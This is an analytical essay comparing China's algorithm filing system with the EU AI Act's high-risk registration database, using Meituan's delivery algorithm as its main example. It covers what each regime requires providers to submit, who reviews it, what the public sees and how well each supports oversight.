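# China's algorithm filing and the EU AI Act's registration database compared

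## What each system requires to be registered, and from when

An algorithm register is an official database in which organisations record the algorithms or AI systems they build or use. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) lists registers in China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands and several American cities. Canada announced a federal register in November 2025. The British register mainly covers government bodies, while China's register and the one planned by the European Union also cover private companies.

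China's algorithm filing (beian, 备案) is a duty to record an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which then issues a filing number. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a database of certain "high-risk" AI systems. The Chinese duty depends on whether a service can influence the public, while the EU's depends on what people use a system for. Most of the differences in coverage follow from this.

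### China: services that can move the public

The Chinese government has long used filing requirements, and it extended them to algorithms in steps. In 2021, the non-binding *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Comprehensive Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* proposed algorithm filing. The first binding requirement came in 2022 with the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, which cover systems that select, rank or push content to users. The CAC opened an online filing portal and began publishing lists of filings that August.

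The deep synthesis rules of 2023 extended the filing duty to services that generate images, video and voices with AI. The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from the same year, extended it to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. All three are departmental rules, which rank well below national laws but, as Pi and colleagues explain, still bind companies.

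China's system split into two tracks when generative AI arrived. The algorithm filing covers a service and its effects on users. The generative AI filing is a separate, more demanding procedure for large models offered to the public, and it covers the model itself, including its training data and safety measures. Some generative AI services instead go through registration (dengji, 登记), which involves less review and is different from registration in the EU.

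A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly that it can shape what people think or move them to act together. The rules define neither phrase, so providers in borderline cases have only administrative practice to go by. Pi and colleagues report that in practice the test covers every public-facing AI service in China, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users, wherever the developer is based. A narrow reading might cover little beyond news feeds and social networks.

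China's algorithm filing has seven categories, each with its own template: personalised recommendation, information retrieval, content filtering, ranking, scheduling decisions, generative AI offered directly to users, and generative AI supplied as technical support to business clients. Companies in the last category file even though they may never deal with the public, so "public-facing" is a slightly too narrow description of what the filing covers.

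A provider that has not filed may be unable to launch, or may face a forced takedown or a fine. Some app stores now require a filing number before they list a new app.

### The EU: systems used for listed purposes

The AI Act sorts AI into four tiers of risk, according to the European Commission's published FAQ. The Act bans some practices outright, such as using AI to detect employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems are lawful but subject to strict duties. A third tier, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, is subject to disclosure duties. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which were estimated to make up 85% of all AI systems when the Commission was preparing its proposal. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different systems run, have separate duties and are not registered in the EU database.

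The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk by two routes. The first covers AI systems that are products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of those products, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices are the usual example. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

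Only systems listed in Annex III must be registered in the EU database. Under Article 49 of the *EU AI Act*, a provider must register itself and its system before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, even if it judges the system not to be high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 71* also requires an entry from any deployer (an organisation using a system) that is a public authority or acts on behalf of one. For example, the maker of exam-marking software registers the product, and a city school authority that uses it makes a second entry, but a private school using the same software does not have to register anything.

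Some Annex III systems do not appear in the public part of the database. Article 49(4) requires systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control to be registered in a secure section closed to the public. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as AI that helps to run a power grid, are not in the EU database because Article 49(5) leaves their registration to the member states.

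It is less clear why AI built into products doesn't have to be registered, since neither Article 49 nor Article 71 includes a reason. It is probably because these products already go through a conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements, under their own sector's law. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act follow the same logic by requiring the manufacturer to use the product law's assessment procedure even when the system also falls under Annex III.

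### Four products under both laws

Four ordinary products show how far apart the two duties lie.

| Product | Filing in China | Entry in the EU database | Other EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-video recommender | Yes: algorithm filing | No | Digital Services Act duties for very large platforms |
| CV-screening tool | Probably not, if employers use it internally | Yes: the provider, plus any public body that uses it | High-risk requirements from December 2027 |
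| Credit-scoring system | Probably not, if lenders use it internally | Yes: the provider, plus any public body that uses it | High-risk requirements from December 2027 |
| Public chatbot | Yes: algorithm filing, and generative AI filing for the model | No, unless its purpose falls under Annex III | Disclosure duties; separate duties for the underlying model |

The CAC wrote its 2022 rules for systems like the short-video recommender. Annex III has no entry for recommending content, so the same feed needs no registration in the EU. However, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, reduce them and submit to audits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) makes those duties the starting point for examining AI inside such a platform, and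 gives the Commission the power to supervise that AI under the AI Act as well. A smaller video app does not have to carry out the risk assessment, undergo the audit or register its recommender in the EU.

The position reverses for the CV-screening tool. Recruitment and credit assessment are both Annex III uses, according to the law firm Cobalt's summary of the 2026 changes. The supplier of a screening tool will have to register it, and so will a bank that builds a scoring model for its own use, because the bank counts as the provider. In China, neither product fits the filing test easily. A recruiter's ranking of applicants or a bank's estimate of default is not a service to the public, and none of the seven filing categories names hiring or lending. This is an inference from the scope that Pi and colleagues describe, not a CAC ruling, and other Chinese rules may apply to hiring and lending.

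The chatbot faces the Chinese system's most demanding requirements. In the EU, its provider mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. According to the law firm Reed Smith, this duty began to apply on 2 August 2026 under the Act's transparency rules. Providers of generative systems must also mark what those systems produce as artificial. The Regulation gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply.

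None of the four, in its ordinary form, belongs in both registers, but some products would. A public job site that recommends vacancies to millions of users and also filters their applications for employers would probably need a filing in China for the recommendations and an entry in the EU for the filtering. China's filing applies to companies, while the EU makes public authorities register their own use of Annex III systems.

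### Where each register stands in December 2026

The Chinese register has been running for more than four years. In November 2025 its public list held 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities, by the count of Pi and colleagues. About three quarters of those entities had filed a single algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. Growth was slow until mid-2023, then accelerated with generative AI, which made up nearly 88% of the list by 2025. Both generative AI categories belong to the algorithm filing, so the list does not show that thousands of large models have passed the more demanding generative AI filing.

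The number of entries in China's registry doesn't show how many services people use, because some local governments pay companies to file. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm. The list does show how early companies can file. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before it launched the language model that made it famous.

The EU database does not exist yet. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most high-risk rules were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026,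 the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026.

The database has also been delayed. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported for the news site Euractiv that the Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. Article 71 contains no deadline, so it does not bind the Commission to that period. If the database opens in July 2027, providers will have five months to enter their systems before the high-risk rules begin, but if it opens at the very end of the year, the rules will already apply.

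The two delays leave a gap in the law. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These cover the classification of systems, the requirements they must meet, and the obligations of providers and deployers. The Omnibus did not postpone Section 5, which contains the duty to register (Article 49). On a literal reading, that duty has therefore applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, although there is no database in which to register. Henning cautiously raised this possibility days before that date.

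There is, however, a good argument that high-risk systems need not be registered until December 2027. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but those systems get their high-risk status from Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. Until that section applies, there is arguably no high-risk system in the legal sense to register. Article 16, which includes registration among the provider's obligations, is in Section 3 and has also been postponed. But the legislators clearly had registration in mind. The same Regulation shortens the form for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk, and its preamble calls their registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The European Parliament and Council also left the date of Article 49 unchanged, though they could easily have changed it.

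The argument from classification seems better, because it fits the stated purpose of the delay and avoids imposing a duty that nobody can perform. The official timeline is at least consistent with it, since none of the seven milestones that European Parliament Research lists is for registration alone. But the Regulation has no transitional rule on this point, and the formal position remains open. The uncertainty mainly affects companies that bring a new Annex III system to market between August 2026 and December 2027. They have nowhere to submit the necessary information, but a cautious provider can keep it ready.

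Older systems may never appear in the database. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. A CV-screening tool that went on sale in 2025 and keeps the same design can stay on the market unregistered, and so can new copies of it. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

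## What is submitted, who checks it and what the public sees

Meituan, one of China's two dominant food delivery companies, uses an algorithm to assign orders to riders. Such algorithms are among the few products likely to fall under both laws. China has a filing category for them, "scheduling decisions", and Annex III of the AI Act covers some software that allocates work.

### Meituan's entry in the Chinese register

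The CAC's first public list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), has 30 entries. The entry for Meituan's algorithm is a few lines long. The CAC published the list on 12 August 2022, according to *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022), a Reuters report in The Star.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Meituan delivery scheduling algorithm (美团配送调度决策算法) |
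| Category | Scheduling decisions |
| Company | Beijing Sankuai Technology |
| Products | Three apps: Meituan, Meituan Zhongbao and Meituan Rider |
| Main purpose | Estimates when an order will arrive and matches it to a rider |
| Filing number | 网信算备110108224236605220011号 |

The number is partly a code. In all 30 entries the fifteenth digit matches the algorithm's category, and 5 stands for scheduling.

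The CAC's filing portal has a longer description. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found that Meituan's algorithm calculates four possible delivery times and shows the longest on the order page. Meituan's rival Ele.me wrote that it does not use the minimum time, and explained how riders can ask for more time.

Both companies had reason to stress this. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that riders were speeding and running red lights to avoid fines for lateness, which caused a public outcry. In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" when assigning and assessing deliveries. The 2022 rules required platforms to protect workers' pay and rest.

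### What the company submits

A company files online in two stages. It first files information about itself, and can file an algorithm only once the regulator has approved that information, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the city of Guangzhou.

Pi and colleagues divide the material into three groups:

- **Company information:** the business licence, identity documents for the legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, proof that this person works there, a signed undertaking to comply, and the permit or record that websites and apps need in mainland China.
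- **Algorithm information:** the name, category and purpose, followed by the data sources, model architecture, logic and risk controls. The self-assessment report belongs here too.
- **Product information:** where in each app users encounter the algorithm, how many people use the app each month, which personalisation settings they can change, and how the app protects minors.

In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) describe a form in the portal's user manual on which the company names every dataset used to train the model and its source, and states whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. They found no sign that companies hand over the code.

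The company uploads its self-assessment as a PDF, using the CAC's template for that type of algorithm. All seven templates cover risk mitigation and users' rights. The table, drawn from Pi and colleagues' comparison, shows what else each template covers.

| Type of algorithm | Further topics in the self-assessment |
|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation, information retrieval, ranking | Governance of content; safeguards for diversity of content |
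| Content filtering | Governance of content |
| Scheduling decisions | Evaluation of decisions; security of the model |
| Generative AI as technical support | Security of the model; security of data |
| Generative AI offered to users | Governance of content; security of the model; security of data |

Unlike a video platform, Meituan therefore has to evaluate the decisions its algorithm makes. The scheduling template omits data security, which is odd because matching riders to orders presumably requires their location. The question about personal information elsewhere in the form only partly fills that gap.

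### Review, changes and penalties

Article 25 of the 2022 rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), gives the national or provincial internet regulator 30 working days to respond to a filing. The regulator must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry if the documents are complete, or refuse and give reasons if they are not. The article does not mention refusing a complete filing because the algorithm itself is harmful.

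The review therefore looks like a check of paperwork. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, calls it a review of form, not substance. Pi and colleagues also describe a procedural check, though they could not observe how officials verify technical material. Regulators have stronger powers after filing. Under Article 28, they can assess and inspect an algorithm and set a deadline for fixing problems, and the company must provide technical and data support.

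Once the company has a filing number, it must display the number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information. It must report any change to the filed information within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of ending the service. Retraining a model on last week's orders probably does not need to be reported if the filed description is still accurate, but adding a new data source probably does.

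One filing can cover several products, as with Meituan's three apps. An app that uses several algorithms needs a separate filing for each, according to *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）*, a briefing from the law firm Han Kun (卢, 李 and colleagues, 2023).

The fines are small for a company of Meituan's size. The regulator first warns or publicly criticises a provider that fails to file, and orders it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or if the case is serious, the regulator must suspend the service's information updates and fine the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, roughly €1,200 to €12,000. The same range applies in serious cases of filing with false documents, and the regulator also cancels the filing.

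### What the Chinese public sees

The public sees much less than the regulator. According to 卢 and colleagues, the portal publishes the algorithm's name, type, basic principle, operating mechanism, use and purpose, along with anything else the company chooses to add. The self-assessment, the company's account of its internal safety arrangements and the detailed technical information stay private.

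The published descriptions can be very general. According to Weibo's entry for its "hot search" list, the algorithm adds up the popularity of searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by a rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed this.

Some companies also publish their own notices. 盒马 (Hema), a grocery chain, tells users that its delivery algorithm uses the number of boxes, the weather and the traffic, and assigns new riders easier deliveries. This is more informative than Meituan's entry in the CAC list, but it is the company's own account and includes no figures on how riders fare.

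Accounts differ on how easily people can search the register. Pi and colleagues found no interface for searching or filtering it, only batches of Word documents that researchers have to compile themselves. 刘 writes that the public can look up algorithms through the filing portal. Both may be right if the portal displays individual entries but doesn't let people explore the whole collection. Alternatively, the portal may have changed between the two studies.

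### Before or after launch?

Article 24 gives a provider ten working days to file. The official Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), counts them from the day the service begins (在提供服务之日起十个工作日内), so on that wording a company can launch before it files. If it files on the tenth day and the regulator takes its full 30 working days, the service can run for about eight weeks without a filing number.

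Yet Pi and colleagues describe filing as approval before market entry and write that deploying an algorithm without a filing number is illegal. Liu also reads Articles 24 and 25 as supporting filing before launch. That reading is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 24. Article 25 lets the regulator turn away incomplete documents, but it does not require a company to wait for the answer before launching.

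The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the legal deadline from what a company needs to launch. China's deep synthesis rules require app stores to check the filings and safety assessments of apps that generate synthetic content, and some stores now require a filing number for any new app. A developer that depends on those stores has to file before launch, even though Article 24 allows it to file later.

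The separate filing for large generative AI models takes place before launch. Commentators often call both this and the algorithm filing *beian*, which adds to the mistaken impression that every filing must come before launch.

Meituan filed after launch, since its delivery service had been running for years when the rules took effect in March 2022. For an ordinary algorithm, the law is better read as setting a deadline shortly after launch, though app stores and cautious companies often bring the filing forward. A company that launches on its own website and files on the tenth day appears to comply with Article 24, although a local regulator might see it differently.

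### The same kind of algorithm in the EU

A European platform that builds such an algorithm for its own use counts as the algorithm's provider under the AI Act. Whether the algorithm is high-risk depends on how it chooses riders. Point 4 of Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Ranking riders by their past speed or customer ratings fits that description, but picking the nearest available rider may not.

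Small differences between the Chinese entries could decide whether Annex III would cover the algorithms. Ele.me's entry in the August 2022 list describes giving orders to riders who have enough time and are already heading the right way, which might fall outside Annex III. Hema's algorithm takes account of whether a rider is new, so it seems closer to the EU definition. Meituan's entry is too short to judge whether its algorithm would be covered.

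Suppose the European platform does use riders' past performance. From December 2027, it will have to complete these steps before it puts a new system into service:

1. Set up a quality management system and write technical documentation covering the system's design, data, testing, risks and human oversight.
2. Carry out the conformity assessment by checking the system and its documentation against the Act's requirements.
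3. Sign an EU declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules.
4. Register itself and the system in the EU database.

The platform does all of this itself. Article 43 of the Act prescribes self-assessment for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. Only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body. The platform keeps the technical documentation for ten years and shows it to the authorities if they ask.

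For the database, the platform completes Section A of Annex VIII. It gives its contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of the data the system uses and how it works, the system's market status, and the member states where it is available. It also uploads the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The platform could not use Section B, the shorter form for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk, because the Act always treats an Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk.

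No authority approves an entry in the EU database before launch, and neither Article 49 nor Article 71 provides for a review or a refusal. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 71, the provider enters the data, and the Commission maintains the database and offers technical support. The provider must keep the entry up to date, but the Act sets no fixed deadline like China's ten days.

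National authorities can later demand the documentation, test the system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. A provider that fails to register or to meet its other obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

The public will be able to read the platform's entry, which must be easy to navigate and machine-readable. It will include the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity, which have no equivalent in Meituan's public entry. The technical documentation and test results stay with the provider. The section for policing and migration is closed to the public, and only the authorities can see entries about tests in real-world conditions unless the provider agrees to publish them.

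Riders may still learn little about how the system affects them, because a private delivery platform does not complete Section C. That form is for public authorities that use a high-risk system, and it includes a summary of their assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights.

### Generative models

China's generative AI filing involves far more checking than Meituan's algorithm filing. The provider submits a safety assessment, a service agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. According to the Guangzhou guide, it also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its additional content controls and one without. Officials can presumably compare the two to see how much unwanted content the model itself avoids producing and how much the added controls block.

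The provider first obtains a form from the provincial internet regulator, then assesses its own model and submits the documents and accounts. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model's safety. If the model fails, the provider revises the documents or changes the model and tries again. If it passes, the national regulator reviews and tests it a second time. If it fails this second round, the provider must start the filing over. The guide gives no time limit for either round. Pi and colleagues add that the offline consultations and testing have no explicit legal basis.

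A service that uses an already filed model, for example through a programming interface, can register (dengji) without submitting a safety assessment report. The CAC regularly publishes the names and numbers of filed and registered services, but not the test questions, keywords or results.

The EU has no equivalent test before launch. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The authorities receive the technical documentation only if they ask for it.

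The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, so the notification can come during training. The provider may argue that the model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

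These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through a programming interface or its source code, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

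Individual notifications are not public, but Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list, and it is unclear whether the Commission had published one by December 2026.

### The four procedures compared

| | China: algorithm filing | China: generative AI filing | EU: database entry | EU: general-purpose models |
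|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Large model offered to the public that meets the same test | Use listed in Annex III | Any general-purpose model; notification and extra duties for systemic risk |
| **Timing** | Within 10 working days of launch; often earlier in practice | Before launch | Before launch | Documentation and summary when the model goes on the market; notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
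| **Submission** | Company, algorithm and product information; self-assessment | Also a safety assessment, test questions, blocked keywords, labelling rules and test accounts | Annex VIII form, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Notification above the threshold; technical documentation on request |
| **Reviewer** | National or provincial regulator, mainly for completeness | Provincial regulator, then the CAC, with testing | Nobody before launch; national authorities can check later | Nobody before launch; the Commission can evaluate later |
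| **Effect of refusal** | No filing number; some app stores will not list the app | No launch until the provider passes | No refusal stage; authorities can later order withdrawal | No refusal of launch; the Commission can later restrict or recall the model |
| **Public content** | Short description and filing number | Name of the service and its number | Most of the entry, except restricted sections | Training-data summary; list of systemic-risk models, once published |

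## Which design better supports oversight

Oversight of AI can mean at least three things. A regulator may have the power to stop a system. It may be able to see the whole market, including which kinds of AI are spreading and who supplies them. Or outsiders, such as a rejected job applicant, a journalist or a trade union, may be able to learn enough about a particular use of AI to challenge it. China's design is better at stopping generative models and, for now, at showing regulators the market. The EU's design gives outsiders more information, but only once its database opens.

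The closest existing study, by Pi and colleagues, compares China's register with the UK's rather than the EU's. In the UK register, government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Pi and colleagues conclude that, besides informing the public, a register can reveal patterns across an industry, help regulators enforce rules, and serve as a framework to which regulators can add new duties. They think earlier research concentrated too much on transparency.

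It is hard to say which register works better, mainly because effectiveness depends on what a register is for, and China and the EU want different things from theirs. Outsiders also cannot easily observe how Chinese officials verify what companies submit, or whether they have the staff to do it, so any verdict on the Chinese system rests mostly on its rules and published lists.

### Stopping a system

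The generative AI filing is the best argument for China's design. Officials test the model themselves, and a provider that fails cannot launch. The consequences of skipping a filing also go well beyond the small fines in the 2022 rules. Pi and colleagues mention that the people responsible can face criminal liability in extreme cases, and report that some app stores have removed noncompliant apps.

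The barrier is much lower for ordinary algorithms. Officials mainly check that the documents are complete, and the rules as worded let a company launch before it files. Deterrence then depends on punishment, but China rarely punishes digital platforms, according to *AI Governance in China*, a comparison of Chinese, American and EU law by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025). Punishment could plausibly be rare for chatbots that cannot launch without passing a test because the test leaves little to punish, but that explanation is not plausible for a delivery algorithm that was already running when the company filed.

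The EU database is meant to show market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, which AI systems are on the market or in use. Those authorities can stop a system, though they mostly act after launch. Registration alone cannot stop one.

The 2026 amendments moved some of this power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from a large AI developer. If a national authority asks the Office to act against such a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will. The amendments also made the Commission responsible for assessing systems under the Office's supervision before launch, but only where the Act already requires an outside assessment, which most chatbots will never need.

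Regulators in the EU, like those in China, may not have enough staff. EU countries were slow to appoint national authorities, which helped delay the high-risk rules. According to the preamble to the amendments, the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests the office may not have them yet.

The Chinese regulator can fail a large model for producing forbidden political content as well as for being unsafe, and it has providers submit lists of blocked keywords. Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Communist Party's information control is embedded in Chinese models and can spread abroad with them.

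The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2023) agrees that information control is a central goal of China's algorithm rules, but points out that they also bar excessive price discrimination and protect workers whose tasks an algorithm schedules. Meituan's filing is an example of these worker protections. The register is therefore more than a censorship tool. But the duty to file depends on a service's influence over the public, so the regulator may never learn of a discriminatory hiring tool, while it will learn of a politically awkward chatbot.

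Another advantage of China's procedure is that regulators can extend it quickly. Pi and colleagues borrow the term "regulatory scaffolding" for this. After adding deepfakes and large language models, regulators built the labelling of AI-generated content into the filing procedure in 2025. Draft rules published that December on AI services that imitate human personalities also included a duty to file. The filing requirement began as one provision in rules on recommendation algorithms, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) has called it a "cornerstone" of Chinese AI governance.

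The EU can extend its register too, but less freely. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. A companion chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it, for example, does not obviously fit any of them.

China's filing rules are flexible because their criteria are vague. The CAC can widen the filing duty without amending the rules, and a company has little legal ground for arguing that the duty does not cover it.

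### Seeing the whole market

A register can be informative as a whole even when each entry contains little detail. The Chinese lists show the growth of generative AI and the cities where developers cluster. Officials can also draw on the fuller confidential submissions, so they should be able to spot trends that outsiders cannot.

China's algorithm filing lists probably leave out most tools for hiring and lending. A regulator would need another source to find out how many Chinese employers screen applicants with AI.

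The EU database should answer part of that question. *AICat* (2025), a proposal for cataloguing AI systems under the AI Act, describes it as a way to monitor the uptake of Annex III systems, including those that their providers consider not to be high-risk. The database will list the hiring tools on sale and their suppliers, but it will not show how many companies use each one, because private employers do not register.

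For now, the EU has nothing comparable to the Chinese lists, and the postponement of the high-risk rules will leave a lasting gap, because providers have an incentive to avoid the rules by releasing products before December 2027. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other civil society groups, makes this one of its main objections. Legislators defend the postponement by arguing that companies cannot fairly be held to requirements when the technical standards are missing. EDRi answers that the Commission should have provided guidance and money for the authorities instead of reopening the law.

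The legislators have a reasonable case for delaying the technical requirements, but it does not explain why the register is late. A provider does not need a technical standard to enter a product's name, purpose and countries of sale. The declaration of conformity does depend on the requirements, but providers do not have to include one in the short form for systems they consider not to be high-risk. The Commission could have opened the part of the database for those systems first.

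Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only postponed the problem. If she is right, the trouble lies mainly in the requirements for documentation, testing and quality management, since registration is a small part of the burden.

### Challenging a particular use

Britain's register gives some idea of what happens when organisations describe their own systems and nobody checks. It had fewer than ten entries in 2022, when registration was voluntary. The government made registration mandatory for central departments and some other public bodies in February 2024, and by 2025 there were about eighty entries. No regulator reviews the entries, there is no penalty for leaving one out, and each organisation decides which changes are big enough to report.

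Pi and colleagues examined one of these entries. In 2022, police in Hampshire and Thames Valley registered a tool called DARAT, which was meant to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The entry names the data sources and lists 46 risk factors, but it contains no impact assessment, only a commitment to provide one before deployment.

By 2025, neither the assessment nor any news of the project had appeared. Pi and colleagues learned only from an Amnesty International UK report that the police had put DARAT on hold. The entry had clearly been neglected, since anyone reading the register in 2025 would have thought the tool was still coming. It is less clear whether the police broke a promise, because the assessment may never have been due if they put the project on hold before officers started using the tool. In 2022, a House of Lords committee had recommended regular reviews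 and some form of penalty.

Still, the British register helped outsiders. Amnesty used information from it when investigating police algorithms, and campaigners learned from even an out-of-date entry that a tool existed and what data it relied on. They would have learned far less from a typical entry in the CAC's lists.

As with the British register, organisations write their own entries in the EU database and nobody reviews them beforehand. But the AI Act makes false or missing entries risky, because authorities can demand the underlying documents and impose large fines. EU entries should therefore be more reliable than British ones, if authorities check some of them. Policing is an exception, because a European version of DARAT would probably belong in the closed section of the database, so the public would see less of it than the British public saw of the original.

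Suppose a woman in Lyon applies for a job and an AI tool helps the employer reject her. Article 26 of the AI Act will require the employer to tell her that it used a high-risk system, but will not expressly require it to name the system. If she learns the name, the database will show her the tool's intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and its instructions for use. Her lawyer could then check whether the employer used the tool as its maker intended. An applicant in China would probably find no entry for the tool.

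She could also take her complaint to an equality body, which can obtain the provider's documentation under Article 77 of the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, the equality body has to request it through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. EDRi lists this access among the safeguards that the amendments weaken or complicate. According to the preamble, such bodies keep any existing powers to approach companies directly, but a body without those powers now depends on how quickly the authority works. On the other hand, the AI Office will have to publish its enforcement decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties, which outsiders can use as evidence.

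China's filing system makes companies transparent to the regulator, which does not publish most of what they submit. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a University of Turku comparison of the EU, the US and China, treats this system and the EU's documentation duties as examples of a shared commitment to transparency, but this is true only in a loose sense.

### What China could learn from the EU and the US

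Wang and colleagues argue that China should borrow from both the EU and the US. They criticise China's filing system for focusing on AI that can influence public opinion, whereas the EU and the US impose reporting and certification duties on high-risk systems in a "non-ideological manner". They also find that Chinese enforcement concentrates on regulating operators instead of protecting users, and that organisations deploying AI have lighter obligations than those providing it.

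They recommend that China extend its rules to more of the people involved, including deployers and their employees. They also want more self-regulation by industry, more power for local regulators, and EU-style limits on the use of AI in courts.

The recommendation on deployers is the most convincing. The hiring and lending tools missing from China's register do much of their harm when employers and banks use them, and a duty that falls only on providers of public services will keep missing them. "Non-ideological" is too generous to the EU, though, because deciding that a register should protect fundamental rights is also a political choice. The more useful distinction is that Annex III classifies systems by what people use them for, not by whether they could influence people's opinions.

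China and the EU both address AI risks before and after launch. China's 2025 safety standard for generative AI, which Pi and colleagues describe, covers monitoring outputs and managing risks after launch, and the AI Act requires a conformity assessment before launch. This weakens the contrast Wang and colleagues also draw between China's pre-launch checks and the continuous risk management that the EU and the US require after deployment. The bigger difference is that Chinese officials test large models themselves before launch, while the EU leaves most of the early checking to providers.

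The case for self-regulation and local control is harder to accept. The British experience suggests that organisations left to themselves register little and update their entries even less. Provincial regulators in China already carry out the first review of large models, and some local governments pay companies to file. If a province had the final say, it would be judging companies it is also trying to attract. The national review is a useful check on local regulators, even though they might know the companies better.

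### When providers exempt themselves

The most serious criticism of the EU's design is that providers decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or doing only preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify, but software that scores applicants would not, because it profiles them.

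A provider decides alone whether to exempt its system, and doing so frees it from most of the Act's requirements. During the negotiations on the original Act, legislators therefore required providers to register under Article 49(2) any system they exempt, so that other people can see the exemption and question it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this duty. Providers would only have had to document their assessment before launch, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission argued that the duty's cost was disproportionate because these systems pose little risk and authorities could still ask to see the assessment.

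Critics pointed out that an authority cannot ask for a document if it does not know the system exists. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection board and supervisor, warned that the change would encourage providers to claim undeserved exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, 60 civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals signed a letter against the change. The saving was also small. The European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators* quotes the Commission's own estimate of €100 on average.

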